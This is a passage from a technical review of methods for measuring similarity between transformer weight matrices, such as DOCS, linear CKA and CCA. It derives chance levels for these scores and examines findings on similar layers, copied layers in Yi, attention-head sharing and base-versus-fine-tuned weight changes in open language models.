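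A real layer has thousands of best matches rather than three. To justify the choice of curve, Min and Wang plotted the best matches between the up matrices of layers 4 and 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the histograms looked close to a Gumbel distribution. They also tried averaging all the absolute cosines instead of taking the best ones, but the resulting map of layer similarities was nearly uniform because one strong match barely changes an average over thousands of cosines. If each of 14,336 vectors has a single match with a cosine of 0.5 and is otherwise unrelated to the other matrix, the match raises that vector's average absolute cosine by only 0.00003.

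Exchanging X and Y doesn't change DOCS, but Min and Wang's proof of this contains an error. They treat C as symmetric (Cⱼₖ = Cₖⱼ) and conclude that the two lists of best matches are identical. In the example, C₁₂ is 0.10 and C₂₁ is 0.30, and the lists differ. The result still holds because exchanging the matrices only exchanges the two locations, so their average stays the same.

The columns being compared must also be the vectors that the layer reads from or writes to the stream. The Transformers software library, which Min and Wang used, stores a weight matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The vectors in the up, query, key and value matrices are therefore rows, so Min and Wang transpose these four matrices first. The down matrix and the attention output matrix need no transposing because their columns are already the vectors that the layer writes to the stream. Without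 the transposition, the up matrix would give 4,096 vectors with one entry per neuron, and reordering the neurons of one layer would disrupt the comparison. Gate matrices appear only in their experiment on Mixtral-8x7B, a model with several alternative feed-forward layers at each depth.

### Linear CKA, CCA and SVCCA

Researchers developed the main alternatives to DOCS for activations, where each row of a matrix is an input example and each column is a neuron. For weights, the n coordinates of the residual stream take the place of the examples, and the m parameter vectors take the place of the neurons. Linear CKA is then

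CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of A. XᵀY contains the dot product of every vector in X with every vector in Y, so the numerator uses all the pairs, including the many weak ones. The usual definition first subtracts the average of each column. Min and Wang give the formula without this step, which makes almost no difference for matrices as large as these.

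Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, compares only the subspaces that the columns span. If Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases of these subspaces, both of dimension p, then

CCA(X, Y) = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p

The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Any invertible mixing of the columns leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe linear CKA as a weighted form of CCA, in which each direction counts according to how much of the variance it explains. If the uᵢ and vⱼ are the left singular vectors of X and Y, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the squares of their singular values, then

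CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Setting all the nonzero λᵢ and μⱼ to 1 gives CCA.

CCA is sensitive to noise in directions that hardly matter because it gives every direction equal weight. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that small perturbations can change CCA a great deal when a matrix stretches some directions far more than others. SVCCA drops the directions with small singular values and applies CCA to the rest. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SVCCA* as a fast way to compare layers and networks.

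A more basic problem is that CCA normally can't distinguish between wide weight matrices. Kornblith and colleagues show that no score with CCA's invariance can meaningfully measure similarity between representations that have more dimensions than data points. In a weight matrix, the vectors correspond to the dimensions and their coordinates to the data points. The up matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 vectors with only 4,096 coordinates each, so its vectors normally span the entire 4,096-dimensional space. Any two matrices whose vectors span that space have a CCA of 1, whatever their weights.

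### The argument from orthogonal matrices

Min and Wang's main theoretical argument for DOCS concerns orthogonal matrices, which are square matrices whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles. Let X be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Y be a rotation by an angle θ, with columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). The cosine between each column and its best match in the other matrix is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, so DOCS is 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees.

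Linear CKA doesn't change with the rotation. XᵀY is the rotation matrix, and its squared entries add up to cos²θ + sin²θ + sin²θ + cos²θ = 2. XᵀX and YᵀY are both the identity, with norm √2, so CKA is 2/(√2 · √2) = 1 at every angle. The same calculation gives 1 for every pair of orthogonal matrices of any size. CCA is also 1 for all such pairs, and so is SVCCA if it drops no directions.

Min and Wang also prove that DOCS can be as low as 1/√m, where m is the largest power of two no greater than n. In their construction, the columns of X are the first m coordinate vectors. Y is a Hadamard matrix, which has orthogonal columns and only 1 and −1 as entries, divided by √m and padded with zeros if n is larger than m. Every cosine between a column of X and a column of Y is then 1/√m or −1/√m, so DOCS is 1/√m. With m = 4, the columns of Y are (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and so on, and DOCS is 0.5.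 The entry-by-entry distance ‖X − Y‖ is √(2m), which they offer as evidence that the matrices really differ.

The distance is weak evidence, however. Moving every column of the identity matrix to a new position gives a matrix at the same distance, √(2m), from the original. DOCS correctly gives that pair a score of 1, since reordering neurons doesn't change what the layer computes. The theorem also requires the columns to be orthogonal, which is impossible when there are more columns than dimensions, as in up matrices with 14,336 columns in 4,096 dimensions.

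Whether a similarity score should change under a rotation that mixes a matrix's columns depends on the layer. Rotating the neurons' vectors this way generally changes what a feed-forward layer computes, so the score should drop, as DOCS does. In a head without rotary encoding, rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change what the head computes, so linear CKA, which stays the same, is the better score. In every head, the value matrix can be multiplied by an invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse without changing the head's output. Min and Wang nevertheless dismiss invariance to invertible transformations because they don't expect weight matrices to undergo them.

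### What unrelated matrices score

Min and Wang show similarity maps for a randomly initialised Llama model but don't derive a chance level for any of the scores. The chance levels below were calculated for this report and assume two matrices whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution.

The chance level for DOCS depends on the cosine of two random vectors, which in n dimensions is close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. With n = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016. DOCS compares each vector with 14,336 others, and a normal variable falls more than 3.98 standard deviations from zero about once in 14,336 draws. The typical best match therefore has an absolute cosine of 3.98/64 = 0.062, and the fitted Gumbel curve peaks at about the same value.

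For linear CKA, let the entries have variance 1. Each of the m² dot products in XᵀY then has an average square of n, so the numerator is about nm². In XᵀX, the m diagonal entries are squared lengths, and their squares average n² + 2n. The other m(m − 1) entries have an average square of n. Adding these gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ mn(m + n + 1), and the same goes for Y. Dividing,

CKA ≈ nm² / (mn(m + n + 1)) = m/(m + n + 1)

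With m = 14,336 and n = 4,096, this is 14,336/18,433 = 0.78. Each dot product is tiny relative to the vectors' lengths, but the squares are all positive, so they add up.

Two published results agree with the formula. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give an approximation for matrices with different numbers of columns that reduces to m/(m + n + 1) when the numbers are equal. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap between two attention heads by the cosine between their matrices WᵀW, where W has one row per head dimension. This cosine equals linear CKA without centring. They proved that its chance level is about 128/(768 + 128 + 1) = 0.1427 for random heads of size 128 in a stream of width 768. A simulation with 1,000 pairs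 of random matrices gave the same value.

The following table applies the calculations to several shapes. The chance level of CCA is m/n if there are fewer vectors than dimensions, and 1 otherwise.

| Matrix | Vectors | Dimensions | DOCS | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up matrix, Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Query matrix, Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 |
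| Key matrix, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shazeer's plain layer | 3,072 | 768 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Single head of size 128 | 128 | 768 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The DOCS column varies least, although its values still double from the wide model to the narrow one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a similar quantity in their 768-wide model. The average best-match cosine between randomly initialised sets of vectors was 0.126 for one kind and 0.130 for the other. Their vectors describe pieces of weight matrices, not neurons, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the table. The linear CKA column varies so much that a score of 0.5 is strong evidence of similarity between two key matrices, exactly chance for two query matrices and well below chance for two up matrices.

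When Min and Wang applied linear CKA to the up matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the scores fell between 0.78 and 0.80. Given the chance levels above, one would expect such scores from matrices of this shape that have little or nothing in common. Min and Wang thought the scores probably arose because CKA does not distinguish between orthogonal matrices, but CKA would give orthogonal matrices a score of 1.

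They also offer direct evidence that Llama's matrices are nearly orthogonal. They averaged the absolute cosines between the columns within each query and attention output matrix. Most of Llama's matrices had lower averages than the benchmark I + θv1ᵀ with θ = 0.003, which is the identity matrix with a small random vector θv added to every column. However, a completely random matrix would pass this test too. Adding the same vector to all 4,096 columns gives them an average cosine of about 0.036, while columns of independent random numbers average only 0.012. Each pair of columns in a random matrix is nearly at right angles, but there are over eight million pairs, and together their small overlaps lower CKA from 1 to 0.50.

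Trained weights are not independent normal draws, so a score slightly above these chance levels doesn't prove that two matrices contain matching neurons. If the large weights in both matrices fall mostly on the same few stream coordinates, the vectors effectively have fewer dimensions and the cosines between them vary more. With 1,000 effective dimensions instead of 4,096, the chance level of DOCS would be 0.13 rather than 0.06. One way to check for this effect is to reverse the signs of randomly chosen stream coordinates in just one of the matrices and recompute the score. This keeps the sizes of the weights but removes any real agreement between the vectors.

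### Correcting linear CKA

Debiased CKA removes the chance level from linear CKA by leaving out the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with some small adjustments for centring. These are two n × n tables with a row and a column for each stream coordinate, and the numerator of linear CKA can also be written as the sum of the products of their matching entries. The diagonal entries are sums of squares. For random matrices they are all close to m, so the n diagonal products add up to about nm², the entire numerator calculated above. The other entries are as often negative as positive, and their products cancel on average. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, likewise trace the bias to the terms that pair an example with itself.

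Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices of 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (their formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the recordings with random numbers, and it changed little when they shuffled the real recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases. They recommend running both controls for any use of CKA.

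A more general approach is to shuffle one of the matrices many times and use the resulting scores as the chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that CKA calibrated this way closely matched debiased CKA across a range of matrix widths. Calibration doesn't require a new derivation for each score, so it would also work for DOCS, which has no debiased formula.

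Chun and colleagues propose a further correction for experiments that record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Comparisons of weights don't need it, because a weight matrix contains every neuron in its layer. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies debiased CKA to weights, together with a one-to-one matching step, to test whether two models have a common origin.

### Two tests of DOCS on Llama

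Min and Wang compared DOCS with seven other similarity scores on the up matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed each score for all pairs of layers. For each layer, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly its scores with the other layers were distributed, and then averaged the coefficients over layers. A coefficient of 0 would mean that a layer is equally similar to all the others.

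| Score | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| DOCS | 0.0745 |
| Linear HSIC | 0.0617 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0488 |
| SVCCA | 0.0225 |
| SVCCA, nuclear version | 0.0186 |
| CCA, both versions | 0.0098 |
| Linear regression | 0.0098 |

Linear HSIC is the numerator of linear CKA divided by (n − 1)², without the correction for the size of the weights. The paper lists it as asymmetric, but ‖YᵀX‖ and ‖XᵀY‖ are always equal. The nuclear versions add up singular values, while the standard versions add up their squares. The linear regression score measures how much of one matrix lies in the span of the other. Like CCA, it should be exactly 1 for any two up matrices of full rank, so the small variation in both scores may be rounding error.

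DOCS has the highest Gini coefficient, and its map of layers has a clear band of high scores near the diagonal, between neighbouring layers. But a high coefficient only shows that the high scores are concentrated in a few pairs of layers, not that these are the right pairs. Linear HSIC gives higher scores to layers with larger weights, so its coefficient could be high even if no two layers had anything in common. The coefficient also depends on the chance level. If a layer's CKA scores average 0.85, subtracting the chance level of 0.78 from each score multiplies the coefficient by about 12 without changing their order.

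In the other test, which has a known answer, Min and Wang compared the up and down matrices of the base model Llama-3.1-8B with those of its instruction-tuned version and of a copy with random weights. For each similarity measure, they divided the base-tuned score by the base-random score. This ratio was about ten times as high for DOCS as for linear CKA and the two versions of SVCCA.

Chance levels account for most of this advantage over CKA. No score can exceed 1, so if unrelated matrices get 0.78 from linear CKA, its ratio can't be much more than 1/0.78, or about 1.3, even if the tuned model is identical to the base model. The limit for DOCS is 1/0.062, or about 16. These limits differ by a factor of 12.5, close to the tenfold difference that Min and Wang found. Debiased CKA scores close to zero against random weights, so it would probably have beaten DOCS by a wide margin in the same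 test. The test shows that raw DOCS scores are easier to read than raw CKA scores on wide matrices, but not that DOCS is better at finding shared neurons.

### What DOCS can miss

Min and Wang argue that scores like CKA, which add up all the pairs, can dilute strong matches between individual vectors. Comparing DOCS with debiased CKA on random up matrices of Llama's size that share some vectors gives more mixed results.

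| What the matrices share | DOCS | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0 |
| Exact copies of 10% of the vectors | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Exact copies of 50% of the vectors | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A match for every vector, with cosine 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

DOCS is much better than CKA at detecting a moderate resemblance across all neurons, because CKA squares the cosines. But the DOCS score barely rises when 1,434 neurons are perfect copies, since the location of the Gumbel curve follows the bulk of the best matches, and the other 90% of those matches are still at chance level. Min and Wang consider this robustness to outliers an advantage, but it is a drawback for finding out whether two models share a small set of neurons. The full list of best matches would be more useful for that than a single score.

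DOCS can match several vectors to the same vector. If X contains the vectors a, a and b, and Y contains a, b and b, every vector has a perfect match and DOCS is 1, yet no reordering turns one matrix into the other. Zeng and colleagues' one-to-one matching avoids this. DOCS also treats the up and down matrices separately. A neuron's up vector could have its best match in neuron 9 of the other layer and its output vector in neuron 40, so both matrices can score high even if the layers don't contain the same complete neurons. Because it ignores signs, DOCS counts a reversed gate vector as a perfect match, even though the reversal changes what the neuron does.

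DOCS works less well on attention matrices because a rotation inside a head can hide every match. In the earlier example of a head of size 64, such a rotation left no query row with a cosine above 0.125 to any old row. If all 12 heads of a model of width 768 are rotated this way, and its query vectors are all orthonormal, the old and new query matrices have a DOCS score of only about 0.13, though their linear CKA is still 1. Unrelated matrices of this shape would have a DOCS score of 0.12. A low DOCS score between the attention matrices of two independently trained models is therefore very weak evidence that they differ.

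DOCS and linear CKA can both fall to chance level for equivalent models if the residual stream of only one model is rotated. Both scores also need models of the same width. CKA can compare activations from models of different widths because the rows it matches are input examples, and both models can process the same text. When it compares weights, the rows are residual stream coordinates, and their number equals the model's width.

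## Similar layers, heads and experts inside one model

All the layers of a model read from and write to the same residual stream, so their weights are already in the same coordinates. One can compare a neuron in layer 5 with a neuron in layer 20 directly by cosine similarity, and only the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Min and Wang used DOCS to compare layers within open models from 2023 and 2024, including Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. They found several patterns that recur across models, but most of their explanations are untested guesses.

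### Neighbouring layers and the two ends of the model

In gemma-2-27b-it, the DOCS scores of the query, key and down matrices were highest between adjacent layers and fell with distance. Min and Wang found the same pattern for other matrices and models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of up matrices within layers 7 to 12 scored about twice as high as other pairs of up matrices.

Layers 7 to 12 are only weakly similar, even though they score twice as high with one another as other pairs do. If the other pairs are near the chance level of 0.06, layers 7 to 12 score about 0.12, which means that a typical neuron and its best match in a nearby layer are about 83 degrees apart. The layers have more in common than unrelated matrices would, but they are far from being copies.

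Min and Wang suggest that training leaves similar neurons in the layers that best suit their function. Another possibility is that nearby layers put their largest weights on the same few stream coordinates, which would make the best matches closer even when the neurons are unrelated. Their control, a Llama model with random weights, can't rule this out because its weights are spread evenly over the coordinates, but the sign-reversal check described earlier could.

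Studies of activations fit the idea that nearby layers do related work, although similar activations don't imply similar weights. *Loop-μP* (2026) found that in trained models of 12 and 24 layers, the vectors that layers add to the residual stream point in similar directions mainly when the layers are close together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers turn the stream by a large angle in models of any depth, while each middle layer turns it by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. A deeper model therefore seems to divide the same work into smaller steps.

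In gemma-2-27b-it, the scores fall with distance but rise again for the layers furthest apart, at the start and end of the model. Min and Wang hypothesize that this happens because both ends are closely connected to the token embeddings. The rise depends on very few comparisons, since a model with 46 layers has only one pair of layers at distance 45 and two at distance 44. A natural test of the hypothesis would be to compare models like Gemma 2, which use a single table both to embed tokens and to predict them, with models that use two. Min and Wang report similar curves for other models but don't make this comparison.

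DOCS also ignores signs, so it would count the first and last layers of Gemma 2 as similar even if the last layers remove directions that the first layers write. This may matter, because in *Loop-μP* the vectors that the last layers added had negative cosines with those that the early layers added. Signed cosines between the output vectors would show whether this happens in Gemma 2.

### Clusters of value matrices

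In the value matrices of four models, Min and Wang found two groups of consecutive layers with high scores within each group. The group in the middle is distinct, and the one towards the end is fainter.

| Model | Layers | Centre of the middle cluster | Late cluster begins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | 42 | layer 19 (45% of depth) | layer 27 (64%) |
| gemma-2-27b | 46 | layer 19 (41%) | layer 33 (72%) |
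| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layer 10 (31%) | layer 21 (66%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | layer 10 (31%) | layer 23 (72%) |

Min and Wang think training always produces this pattern and sorts layers into groups with distinct functions. But they did not examine what the layers in a cluster do, and Llama-3.1-70B has more than two clusters, so at least the number of clusters is not universal. The gaps between clusters are weaker evidence than the clusters themselves, because the vectors inside a head's value matrix can be mixed freely without changing the head. Two layers with a low score may therefore still contain similar heads.

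Some independent evidence suggests that models go through similar stages. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 24 open models on 2,048 web texts and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by activation at every layer. These neighbours tended to match between layers at corresponding depths of different models, but not between layers at different depths of the same model. For one sample text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of ten neighbours in common, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none. The middle clusters in the value matrices of these two models are centred on layers 10 and 19. This could be a coincidence, since Wolfram and Schein picked the example as an illustration, but an investigation of what the clusters do could start by comparing those layers.

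### The odd expert in Mixtral

Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model with eight feed-forward layers, the experts, at each depth. A small router chooses two of them for each token. Min and Wang compared the gate, up and down matrices of the experts within each layer. In many layers, one expert had low similarity scores with all the others. In the layer they show, it is the third expert, but the numbering is arbitrary because reordering the experts along with the router's weights gives the same model.

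They guess that the router was unbalanced during training and sent much of the data to a single expert, but they did not count tokens. With an open model, anyone can run text through the router and see whether the odd expert gets an unusual share of tokens, although that share may have changed since early in training, when the experts diverged.

### Copied layers in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat

The matching layers that Min and Wang found with DOCS in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, beginning with layers 9 and 25, are always 16 layers apart. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), explains this spacing. The company built the 48-layer Yi-9B from the smaller Yi-6B by duplicating layers 12 to 28. The copies became layers 28 to 44, so each is 16 layers after its original. The model that Min and Wang tested was developed from Yi. According to the model card *Yi 1.5 9B Chat 16K*, Yi-1.5 is Yi after pre-training on another 500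 billion tokens and fine-tuning on 3 million samples.

The developer's account therefore confirms that layers repeat at a spacing of 16, but not where the repetition starts. By 01.AI's numbers, layer 12 should be the first with a match, and layers 9 to 11 should have none. Counting from 0 instead of 1 would explain only one layer of this three-layer difference. Perhaps 01.AI duplicated other layers for Yi-1.5, or Min and Wang misjudged the edge of the pattern on their map. The weights are public, so recomputing the score for layers 9 and 25 would help settle this.

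Even with this discrepancy, the case is good evidence for DOCS, which detected copied layers after at least 500 billion tokens of training in which the copies could have diverged.

Min and Wang supposed that the Yi team built Yi-9B from Yi-6B to save training costs. *Dive Deeper into Yi-9B*, a post by the team, gives a different reason. They expected little benefit from training Yi-6B further, so they decided to enlarge it first. Widening the model made it significantly worse, so they added layers instead, and looked for layers whose output had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their input.

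This choice helps to explain why the activations did not reveal the copies. A layer with a cosine close to 1 barely changes the stream, so all the layers in that part of the model receive nearly the same input. The high chance level of linear CKA may have hidden the remaining differences between layers. Random activations of the 11,008 neurons in a Yi layer would score 0.998 on a 20-token sentence, by the formula given earlier with tokens in place of stream coordinates. If the input sentences were about that short, the map would probably be nearly uniform whatever the layers had in common.

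Other developers have copied layers too, so a similarity map can reflect how someone built a model as well as what it learned. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes several methods. SOLAR stacks copies of all but the bottom and top layers, which would leave matches between distant layers, as in Yi. LLaMA PRO inserts copies inside the model and sets their output matrices to zero, so a new layer adds nothing at first. Another method starts each new layer as the average of the layers on either side. Layers inserted in either of these last two ways would look like naturally similar neighbours. For example, the average of two vectors of equal length at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with both, far higher than the scores in Llama.

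### Replacing one layer with another

Layers can be similar without being interchangeable. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) gave a run of middle layers the weights of the centre layer, which is a stronger test than replacing one layer with its neighbour. The model did much worse than when those layers were skipped. In Llama2-7B, skipping layers preserved the usual pattern of cosines between the residual stream at different depths, while repeating the centre layer made the stream drift out of its normal range, and its variance behaved abnormally in the last two layers. The paper attributes this to the repeated layer adding the same kind of thing again and again, which produces inputs unlike those the later layers were trained on.

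Adding a copy can be harmless, however. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how developers enlarged another model, with 8 billion parameters, by duplicating layers. Like the Yi team, they chose layers by the cosine between each layer's input and output, which was close to 1 from the 7th layer to the 29th. Before any further training, the enlarged model did about as well on benchmarks as the original. This is weak evidence that different layers can replace each other, because a layer that hardly changes the residual stream will do little damage wherever it is placed.

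Looped transformers share weights from the beginning, because the stream passes through the same layers several times. *Loop-μP* trained such models with four passes and measured what each pass added to the stream. Among the first three passes, the contributions of adjacent passes had cosines between 0.60 and 0.70, but the last pass's contribution had a weak or negative cosine with the others. Identical weights can therefore make very different contributions when the stream they receive differs.

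### Heads with similar weights and similar attention maps

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, compared individual heads by joining each head's query and key matrices into one long list of numbers and computing the cosine between the lists of different heads. Llama2-7B has 1,024 heads, and each head's list has about a million numbers. Two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so even a small cosine can be well above chance, and the most similar heads in a model need not be close to identical.

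They then tested whether these heads also have similar attention maps. They ranked pairs of heads by how similar their weights were, and again by how similar their maps were on 100 texts at a time. They took the same number of pairs from the top of each ranking and counted how many appeared in both. The overlap averaged 97.10%. It was 100% for a translation dataset and for WSC, a set of pronoun puzzles, and 91.30% for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

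Comparing the matrices entry by entry makes more sense for Llama 2 than for GPT-2, because Llama 2's rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom to mix query rows. If two heads have nearly the same query and key weights and receive similar inputs, their attention maps have to be similar.

The figures cover only one model and the top of the ranking, and Cao and colleagues don't state how many pairs they took. In an appendix, they describe averaging the weight similarity over ten samples from Wikipedia. A cosine between fixed weights does not depend on any text, so it is unclear what they averaged. If the score used queries and keys computed from the samples, its agreement with the attention maps would be much less surprising.

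Heads with similar attention maps can still have different raw weights. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared attention maps across the layers of four Llama and Gemma models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. When the researchers averaged all the heads in a layer, the divergence between most pairs of layers was around 0.05. When they matched individual heads in adjacent layers by position, it was about 0.2, no better than with random matches. Matching each head with the most similar one brought it below 0.1 in most layers.

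Shared attention to the same tokens may explain part of this agreement. Mu and colleagues cite evidence that a few fixed tokens attract much of the attention in language models, and two heads that both attend to those tokens will have similar attention maps whatever else they do.

The queries, keys and values of adjacent layers were much less alike than their attention maps. Mu and colleagues conclude that the layers capture different features. Another possible explanation is that the queries and keys may be in different coordinates, since rotary encoding still allows some rotation inside a head. A search for similar raw weights will therefore miss some heads that attend in the same way.

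### Sharing weights between heads

Cao and colleagues also tested whether one head can use another's weights. For each head, their method DirectShare finds the best match in an earlier layer. In the most similar pairs, it then replaces the later head's query, key and value matrices with those of the earlier head. A second method, PostShare, first trains the model on Wikipedia with a penalty that makes the chosen heads more similar. The table shows the accuracy of Llama2-7B in percent.

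| Benchmark | Original | 10% shared | 30% shared | 30% shared, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.69 | 43.43 | 26.53 | 33.36 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 70.67 | 67.74 | 54.43 | 66.57 |
| RACE-middle (reading comprehension) | 33.15 | 28.34 | 21.45 | 29.81 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 32.20 | 28.75 | 26.24 | 26.38 |

MMLU questions have four options, so 26.53% is hardly better than guessing. Sharing 10% lowers the score by a few points, and sharing 30% eliminates most of the model's ability on this test, although it removes only about a tenth of all the parameters. Training recovers some of the loss.

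Cao and colleagues emphasise that with 30% sharing the model kept 99.51% of its performance on five reasoning benchmarks. This is no evidence that the shared heads work, because the original model was close to chance on these benchmarks. It scored 32.98% on one test with three possible answers and 49.82% on another with two.

Comparisons with other methods are better evidence of similarity. LLM-Pruner, which removes weights, lowered the MMLU score to 38.11% when it cut as many attention parameters as the 10% setting saves, so reusing a similar head's weights did less harm than removing weights. How the partner is chosen also matters. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, another model, Baichuan2-7B, scored 65.56% with 30% sharing when heads were matched by their joined query and key weights, but 51.09% when each matrix was matched separately. This makes sense, because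 a query matrix from one head and a key matrix from another don't form a meaningful QK product.

DirectShare may also make the heads look less interchangeable than they are. It leaves each head's output matrix in place, and the coordinates of the values inside a head are arbitrary, so a head that receives another's value matrix may combine it with an output matrix that uses different coordinates. Sharing the output matrix as well, or first converting the values to the receiving head's coordinates, would be a fairer test of whether two heads do the same job.

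Cao and colleagues extended the method to feed-forward layers, matching them by the cosine similarity of their joined gate, up and down matrices. An entry-by-entry comparison is harder to justify here, because two layers with the same neurons in a different order could have a cosine similarity near zero.

### Sharing attention instead of weights

More sharing is possible if the heads keep their own value and output matrices and share only their attention maps. Mu and colleagues first tried a simple version in LLaMA3-8B by having a layer reuse the attention maps of the layer before it. In the early layers, even this could make performance collapse. The later layers tolerated much larger changes, including uniform attention to all tokens. How many layers needed accurate attention depended on the task. On PIQA, the model kept 90% of its performance as long as the early layers had accurate attention.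 MMLU required it throughout the first half of the layers, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, required it in the majority of layers.

Their method, LISA, adds two small trained parts to a layer. One rearranges the previous layer's heads to match the current layer's, and the other approximates the remaining difference with query and key matrices a sixth of the usual size. Mu and colleagues used LISA in 53% to 84% of the layers and report accuracy comparable to the original on 13 benchmarks. The added parts amount to 1.1% of the parameters. Throughput rose by up to 19.5% for LLaMA3-8B and 32.3% for LLaMA2-7B. LISA's success shows that adjacent layers have similar attention, but the differences between them matter, since LISA needs both the rearrangement and the correction.

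*ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) shares information that is even less exact, and can share it among all the heads of a layer. The paper found that in long texts, except in the first layer, the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly give the most attention to the same tokens and differ mainly in how many tokens they spread their attention over. The method averages the queries and keys of all 32 heads in a layer into one proxy head, uses it to rank blocks of text by importance, and sets the number of top-ranked blocks separately for each head. Each head still computes attention within its blocks using its own weights, so the method does not require any two heads to be interchangeable.

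On RULER, a benchmark of tasks with up to 128,000 tokens, this version of Llama skipped 69% of the attention computation and scored 90.18 on average, compared with 89.46 with full attention. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M needed four proxy heads instead of one. It skipped 61% of the computation, and its score fell from 87.92 to 87.30.

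## Base models compared with their fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning normally keeps a base model's coordinates, so one can subtract each base matrix W from its fine-tuned counterpart and study the difference ΔW. The cosine between the base and fine-tuned matrices is a poor measure of small changes, though most comparisons start with it.

### How large a change the cosine can show

Treat W as one long vector with length ‖W‖. The relative change is r = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. If ΔW is at right angles to W, the dot product of the old and new weights is ‖W‖² and, by Pythagoras, the new weights have length ‖W‖√(1 + r²). Therefore

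cos(W, W + ΔW) = 1/√(1 + r²)

For a small relative change r, the cosine is about 1 − r²/2, so it stays close to 1. A relative change of 1% gives a cosine of 0.99995, and a change of 13% gives 0.992. A change half as large as the original matrix only lowers the cosine to 0.89.

A right angle is a sensible default assumption, because unrelated vectors with millions of entries are almost perpendicular. The formula fails if training scales all the weights by the same factor, because the cosine ignores length.

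### Eight base and instruct pairs

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Wang computed the cosine and relative change for each tensor (a stored weight matrix or vector) and averaged them within each block. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

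| Model | Mean relative change | Cosine, by block | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | above 0.999 | 0.99998 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | above 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | above 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.994 |
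| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.988 |

The first six models have nearly the same cosine, although Gemma-2-2B changed eight times as much as Mistral.

According to the abstract, no tensor stayed byte-identical and the relative change was always below 0.13. The body of the paper has two small exceptions: two bias vectors in Qwen2.5-7B are the same in the base and fine-tuned versions, and Llama-3.2-1B has an average change of 0.156. An appendix gives 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B, which agrees better with the model's cosines. The averages count a normalisation vector of a few thousand numbers as much as a matrix of millions.

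Instruction tuning doesn't always keep cosines above 0.99. Wang also measured some older models, and the first Gemma 2B had a relative change of 0.61, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a relative change of 0.14, over 20 times that of v0.3. Wang cautions that such comparisons can't isolate a cause, because the models differ in architecture, data and training method.

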